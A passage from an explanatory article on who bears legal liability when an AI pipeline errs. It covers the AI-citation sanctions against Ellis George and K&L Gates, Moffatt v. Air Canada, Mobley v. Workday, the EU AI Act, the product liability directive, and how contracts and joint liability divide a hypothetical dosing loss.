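| 9th to 11th | A K&L Gates associate writes the brief from the outline and his own research | The cases he found himself |
| 12th | Another K&L Gates lawyer comments on the draft | The request and the examples, but not each citation |
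| 13th | Copeland says his firm will finalise and file the brief | Apparently nothing |
| 14th, noon | Wilner receives the brief | Apparently nothing |
| 14th, 4 pm | Wilner tells the lawyers he cannot verify two citations | |
| 14th, 6 pm | The lawyers send a new version with those two replaced | The replacements |

About nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the authorities did not exist. The new version still contained about half a dozen AI errors. The associate's covering email described the two bad citations as "inadvertently included" and did not mention AI. Wilner discovered the use of AI only after ordering the lawyers to explain themselves.

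Both lawyers at K&L Gates relied on Ellis George. The associate had once worked there and trusted its standards, and the other lawyer presumed that the firm would check the citations before filing. K&L Gates blocked lawyers' access to legal AI tools until they had trained on them, and neither lawyer had access. This policy did not help, because the AI's work arrived in an ordinary email from a respected colleague.

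Wilner found that the lawyers' conduct was collectively "tantamount to bad faith" because Copeland had not disclosed the AI, nobody had checked the citations and, perhaps worst of all, the lawyers had sent a second defective brief after a warning. He struck out the briefs and ordered the two firms to pay $31,100, made up of $26,100 for his own fees and $5,000 towards the insurer's legal costs. He penalised no individual lawyer, because their admissions had been "full, fair, and sincere". Lacey was not at fault and paid none of the money, but Wilner refused her the documents she wanted.

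Despite the sworn statements, it is still unclear who submitted the second defective brief. Wilner wrote that K&L Gates sent it, but one of the firm's lawyers swore that Copeland had filed it and that the associate had only written the email. Wilner didn't need to resolve this because he made the firms *jointly and severally* liable, so the insurer could collect the whole sum from either.

The case closely resembles the bad run, with Copeland's outline in the place of S1's note. But the sanctions depended on a duty that lawyers owe to courts. Under the federal rules, a lawyer who presents a brief certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that existing law supports its arguments. R's signature carries no equivalent certification, so a patient who sued R would have to show what a careful physician would have checked.

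### Suing the deployer or the vendor

Someone harmed by an AI pipeline often starts by making a claim against the company they dealt with. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount up to 90 days after buying his ticket, although another page of the website ruled out claims after travel. The airline blamed the chatbot, but British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. It had to take reasonable care that its information was accurate, whether a customer read it on a page or got it from a chatbot. Moffatt received about C$812, including interest and fees. The decision does not bind other courts, but it shows that a customer may win compensation without establishing who built a chatbot or why it went wrong.

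*Mobley v. Workday* tests whether an outsider can sue the vendor instead. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software, and that every one rejected him. He alleges discrimination by race, age and disability. Workday replied that it was not the employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the main claims go ahead on the theory that Workday itself, rather than its software, was the employers' agent in the legal sense. Under that theory, the employers had delegated one of their traditional functions, rejecting applicants, to Workday.

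Lin was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so she had to assume that Mobley's allegations were true. In May 2025 she preliminarily allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants too. The theory may not extend to a wrong dose, because American discrimination statutes expressly cover employers' agents, while negligence law has no such provision for software vendors.

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, also bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and present evidence that somebody else was at fault. If the bad run happened in California, S1's vendor could not argue that S1 acted autonomously, but it could blame the operator for C's vague instruction or R for signing. The statute therefore makes it more valuable to know which party did what.

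### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives most duties to the *provider*, which develops or commissions a system and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A *deployer*, which uses a system in its work, has fewer duties. The duties relevant here apply to *high-risk* systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and medicine.

A company can become a provider without building anything. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 25*, this happens if it does any of the following:

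- puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market
- substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk
- changes the purpose of another system, such as a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk

A hospital that used a general chatbot to set patients' doses could therefore become a provider without writing any code. The original provider would stop being the provider of that system, but would have to help the hospital. Since the 2026 amendment, this help expressly includes technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. However, the original provider owes none of it if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, which gives vendors of general-purpose systems a reason to say so in their terms.

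The provider of a high-risk system must also have a written agreement with each company that supplies a model, tool or component for it. The agreement must specify the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, though not suppliers of general-purpose models.

The Act does not settle who must comply when someone retrains a general-purpose model, as the law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains. Under one test, the modifier becomes the provider of a new model if the change uses about a third of the computation that went into training the original. Hardly any hospital or pipeline operator would reach that level, and writing instructions for C involves no training.

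None of these high-risk duties apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, just before many of the duties would have begun, according to the National Law Review.

| Rules | When they apply |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit | 2 December 2027 |
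| High-risk AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk systems already on the market by the relevant date | Only if their design changes significantly afterwards |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities, even if already on the market | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the exception for existing systems. Under this exception, an operator that launched a medical pipeline in July 2028 might never have to meet the high-risk requirements, as long as it never significantly redesigned the pipeline and had not intended it for public authorities.

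### Six months of logs and ten years to sue

Providers must design high-risk systems to record events automatically. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires the logs to help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. It lists required fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the times of each use, the database the system checked, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

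The database and the verifiers' names are close to what an auditor would want to know about C and R. But C does not identify faces, so its provider could record only that C ran and returned "pass", leave out the source C consulted, and argue that this was enough. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* criticises such logs because records of inputs, outputs and errors can miss poor delegation and oversight, which cause many serious failures.

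Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. activeMind.legal's *Article 19* sets out the provider's duty, and the European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's. Many deployers may struggle to prove that they comply. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* describes mid-sized companies that have a retention policy but cannot show that it covers their AI systems, or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

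Six months is also much shorter than the time a patient has to sue. Under the EU's product liability rules, a claimant has three years from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who could be liable. The claim normally expires ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 if the injury was slow to appear. An operator that deleted its logs after six months might comply with the AI Act but have no logs to show a court. It would be safer to keep at least the records of each hand-off for as long as a claim is possible, within the limits of privacy law.

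### Software as a product

The AI Act can lead to fines, but it does not give a patient compensation. The main EU-wide law for compensation is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces product liability rules from 1985. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text gave the date as 9 December, as does the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Read literally, the original wording left products launched on 9 December itself under neither the old rules nor the new ones. The EU corrected the date in May 2026.

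Software is now expressly a product, apart from free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Claimants have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider how it can be expected to interact with other products.

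The manufacturer of the finished product is liable for defective components that it integrated or allowed others to integrate. The component's manufacturer is liable too if the component made the whole product defective. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, the claimant can also sue its importer or authorised representative. When no responsible company in the EU can be identified, a distributor becomes liable if it fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of the claimant's request.

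Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property that is not used exclusively for professional purposes, or loss of data that is not used professionally. The directive would not have helped Moffatt, who lost only money, and would not help a hospital that had to pay for withdrawing a hundred wrong summaries.

The Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims easier to prove. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI's output. Some recent papers still cite the proposal, but the Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw it, and later did. Anyone who sues a hospital or physician for negligence therefore still depends on national rules of proof.

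### What happens if the log is missing

Under the product liability directive, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal" once the claimant has shown that the claim is plausible. The order must be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an accessible and understandable way, which would matter for a trace of several thousand lines. If the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective, though the defendant may rebut this.

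Suppose the operator of the dosing pipeline is the defendant:

| What the operator did with its log | The patient's claim | The operator's claim against S1's vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Kept and disclosed it | The court judges the evidence | The log shows that S1 reported 50 mg |
| Kept it but refused to disclose it | The court presumes a defect | The operator can hardly rely on a log it withheld |
| Deleted it, or never made one | The presumption for withholding may not apply, but others might | The operator has little evidence |

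The last row may leave a loophole, because a company that never recorded anything has no records at its disposal. Other presumptions partly close it. A court must presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but would find it excessively difficult to prove, for instance because of technical complexity. It must also presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the kind of damage the claimant suffered. When the AI Act's logging rules apply, a claimant could argue that they are such a requirement, and a defendant could reply that a log does not itself prevent injury. Courts have not yet decided the question.

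In the bad run, however, the patient might not need the log, because the trial report shows the mistake and a court could well treat a tenfold error as an "obvious malfunction", which also triggers a presumption. The operator needs the log more, because without it the operator may have to pay for a mistake it cannot trace to S1. For a dosing pipeline, that risk is probably a stronger incentive to keep logs than the threat of a disclosure order.

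### Who answers for the 50 mg?

Suppose that the bad run happens in the EU once all these rules apply, that the operator sells the pipeline under its own name, and that the hospital employs R.

The pipeline's status under the AI Act is uncertain. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains that most clinical decision-support software needs an outside body's approval as a medical device, which makes it high-risk. Software that recommends a dose for a particular patient would probably belong to this group. Software that summarises trials for general reading might not be a medical device. The Commission has also proposed a revision of the medical device rules that would apply much less of the AI Act to such devices.

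A similar doubt affects product liability. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered a newspaper column whose author advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, instead of the correct two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction, but the court held that wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive's preamble also excludes information from the definition of a product. S1's vendor and the operator would argue that the dosing summary is only information. The patient would reply that the defective product is the software that misread the trial report. The patient's argument seems better, since the directive would otherwise do little about software that outputs only text, but no court has ruled on it.

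| Party | Role under the AI Act, if the pipeline is high-risk | What the patient could claim | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1's vendor | Supplier, with a written agreement with the operator | Compensation as maker of a defective component | Whether one misread figure makes a model defective |
| C's vendor | The same | The same | Whether the fault lay in C or in the operator's instruction |
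| Operator | Provider | Compensation as manufacturer of the whole pipeline | Whether a pipeline that produces text is covered |
| Hospital | Deployer | Damages for negligence under national law | Whether ordering a summary counts as using the system |
| R | Person whom the hospital assigns to oversee the system | Damages for negligence, which the hospital often pays | What a careful physician would have opened |

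C's vendor has the best defence. A component maker is not liable if the defect is attributable to the design of the product that contains the component. The operator decided what C would compare, and C's log entry lists only S1's note as the source. The defence would probably fail if C had opened the trial report. The patient might also point out that if a product's purpose is to prevent damage, courts must take into account any failure to prevent it. But that purpose fits the operator's use of C better than it fits a general-purpose model.

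S1's vendor has a weaker position. It could argue that every language model makes some mistakes and that nobody is entitled to expect perfection. A court would then have to decide how many misread doses are acceptable, perhaps by comparing S1 with a human researcher. The vendor is unlikely to benefit from the defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, because vendors have known for years that models misread numbers.

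The hospital could also become a manufacturer if it put its own name on the pipeline or substantially modified it. As a deployer, it would have to ensure that R had the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If R had to sign 60 summaries a day without access to the sources, the hospital would struggle to argue that it had done so. That failure would also help the patient or R to show that the hospital was negligent.

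The directive gives R some protection against becoming a crumple zone. A third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce a manufacturer's liability to the injured person. S1's vendor and the operator therefore could not use the fact that R signed without looking as a reason to pay the patient less, though they might later try to recover some of the money from the hospital.

### What contracts can and cannot move

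Companies along a chain use contracts to decide in advance who will bear a loss. An *indemnity* is a promise to cover another party's loss, and a *liability cap* limits what one party can claim from another. The hospital might ask the operator to indemnify it for wrong doses, and the operator might ask the same of S1's vendor. A large vendor would probably refuse. Several AI companies indemnify business customers against copyright claims over a model's output, but their standard terms generally disclaim responsibility for the output's accuracy and cap the company's liability. The operator may then bear the loss because it had the least bargaining power, even if S1 was most at fault.

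Under Article 15 of the directive, a contract cannot limit or exclude what a company owes to an injured person. Even if S1's vendor had capped its liability to the operator at a year's fees, the patient could still sue the vendor for the full loss.

Contracts do affect who pays in the end. The directive expressly allows a manufacturer that integrates a small company's software to waive its right to recover money from that company. This makes it easier for start-ups to sell components, but the integrator then pays for their mistakes. For larger vendors, national law determines whether a cap on liability holds. An indemnity also depends on the vendor's ability to pay, so the operator would want to know whether a small vendor had insurance.

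The same contracts can cover evidence as well as money. The operator could ask S1's vendor to preserve the exact model version, keep its side of every hand-off record and cooperate after an incident. For high-risk systems, the written agreements under Article 25 are an obvious place for these terms, and the EU's AI Office may publish voluntary template clauses.

### One payment, several shares

If two or more companies are liable for the same damage under the directive, they are jointly and severally liable, as Wilner held the two law firms to be, so the patient can claim the full amount from any of them. The court has to find that company liable, but does not have to decide whether it was 30% or 60% responsible. This suits a pipeline, because the patient has little chance of working out exact shares and no reason to care about them.

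How liability is divided matters to the company that pays, because it can try to recover part of the money from the others. If the patient wins €900,000 from the operator, and a court later decides that the operator, S1's vendor and the hospital should each bear a third, the operator can seek €300,000 from each of the other two.

| Situation | Operator pays | S1's vendor pays | Hospital pays | Patient receives |
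|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone can pay | €300,000 | €300,000 | €300,000 | €900,000 |
| A valid cap limits the vendor's debt to the operator to €50,000 | €550,000 | €50,000 | €300,000 | €900,000 |
| The vendor is insolvent | €600,000, unless national law spreads the loss | €0 | €300,000 or more | €900,000 |

The patient receives the same amount in every row, so any dispute about shares is between parties with lawyers, logs and usually insurers. The technical methods become useful in these disputes. Each party would cite whichever rule for finding fault favoured it, and could hire an expert to replay the run.

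However, judges are unlikely to adopt a formula. In England and Wales, a 1978 statute requires courts to divide a loss as is "just and equitable", taking into account each party's responsibility for the damage. A judge can therefore consider carelessness as well as causation, and can avoid absurd results such as letting two vendors off because each made the same mistake. But the parties cannot easily predict their shares, which gives them a reason to agree on percentages in the contract.

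Where joint liability does not apply, the victim also needs to know each defendant's share of fault. In California, defendants in a negligence case are jointly liable for economic losses such as medical bills, but each pays only its own share of the damages for pain and suffering. If a patient there won $300,000 for pain and suffering, and an insolvent vendor was one-third at fault, the patient would lose $100,000. The other defendants would also have a reason to argue that the vendor's share was larger.
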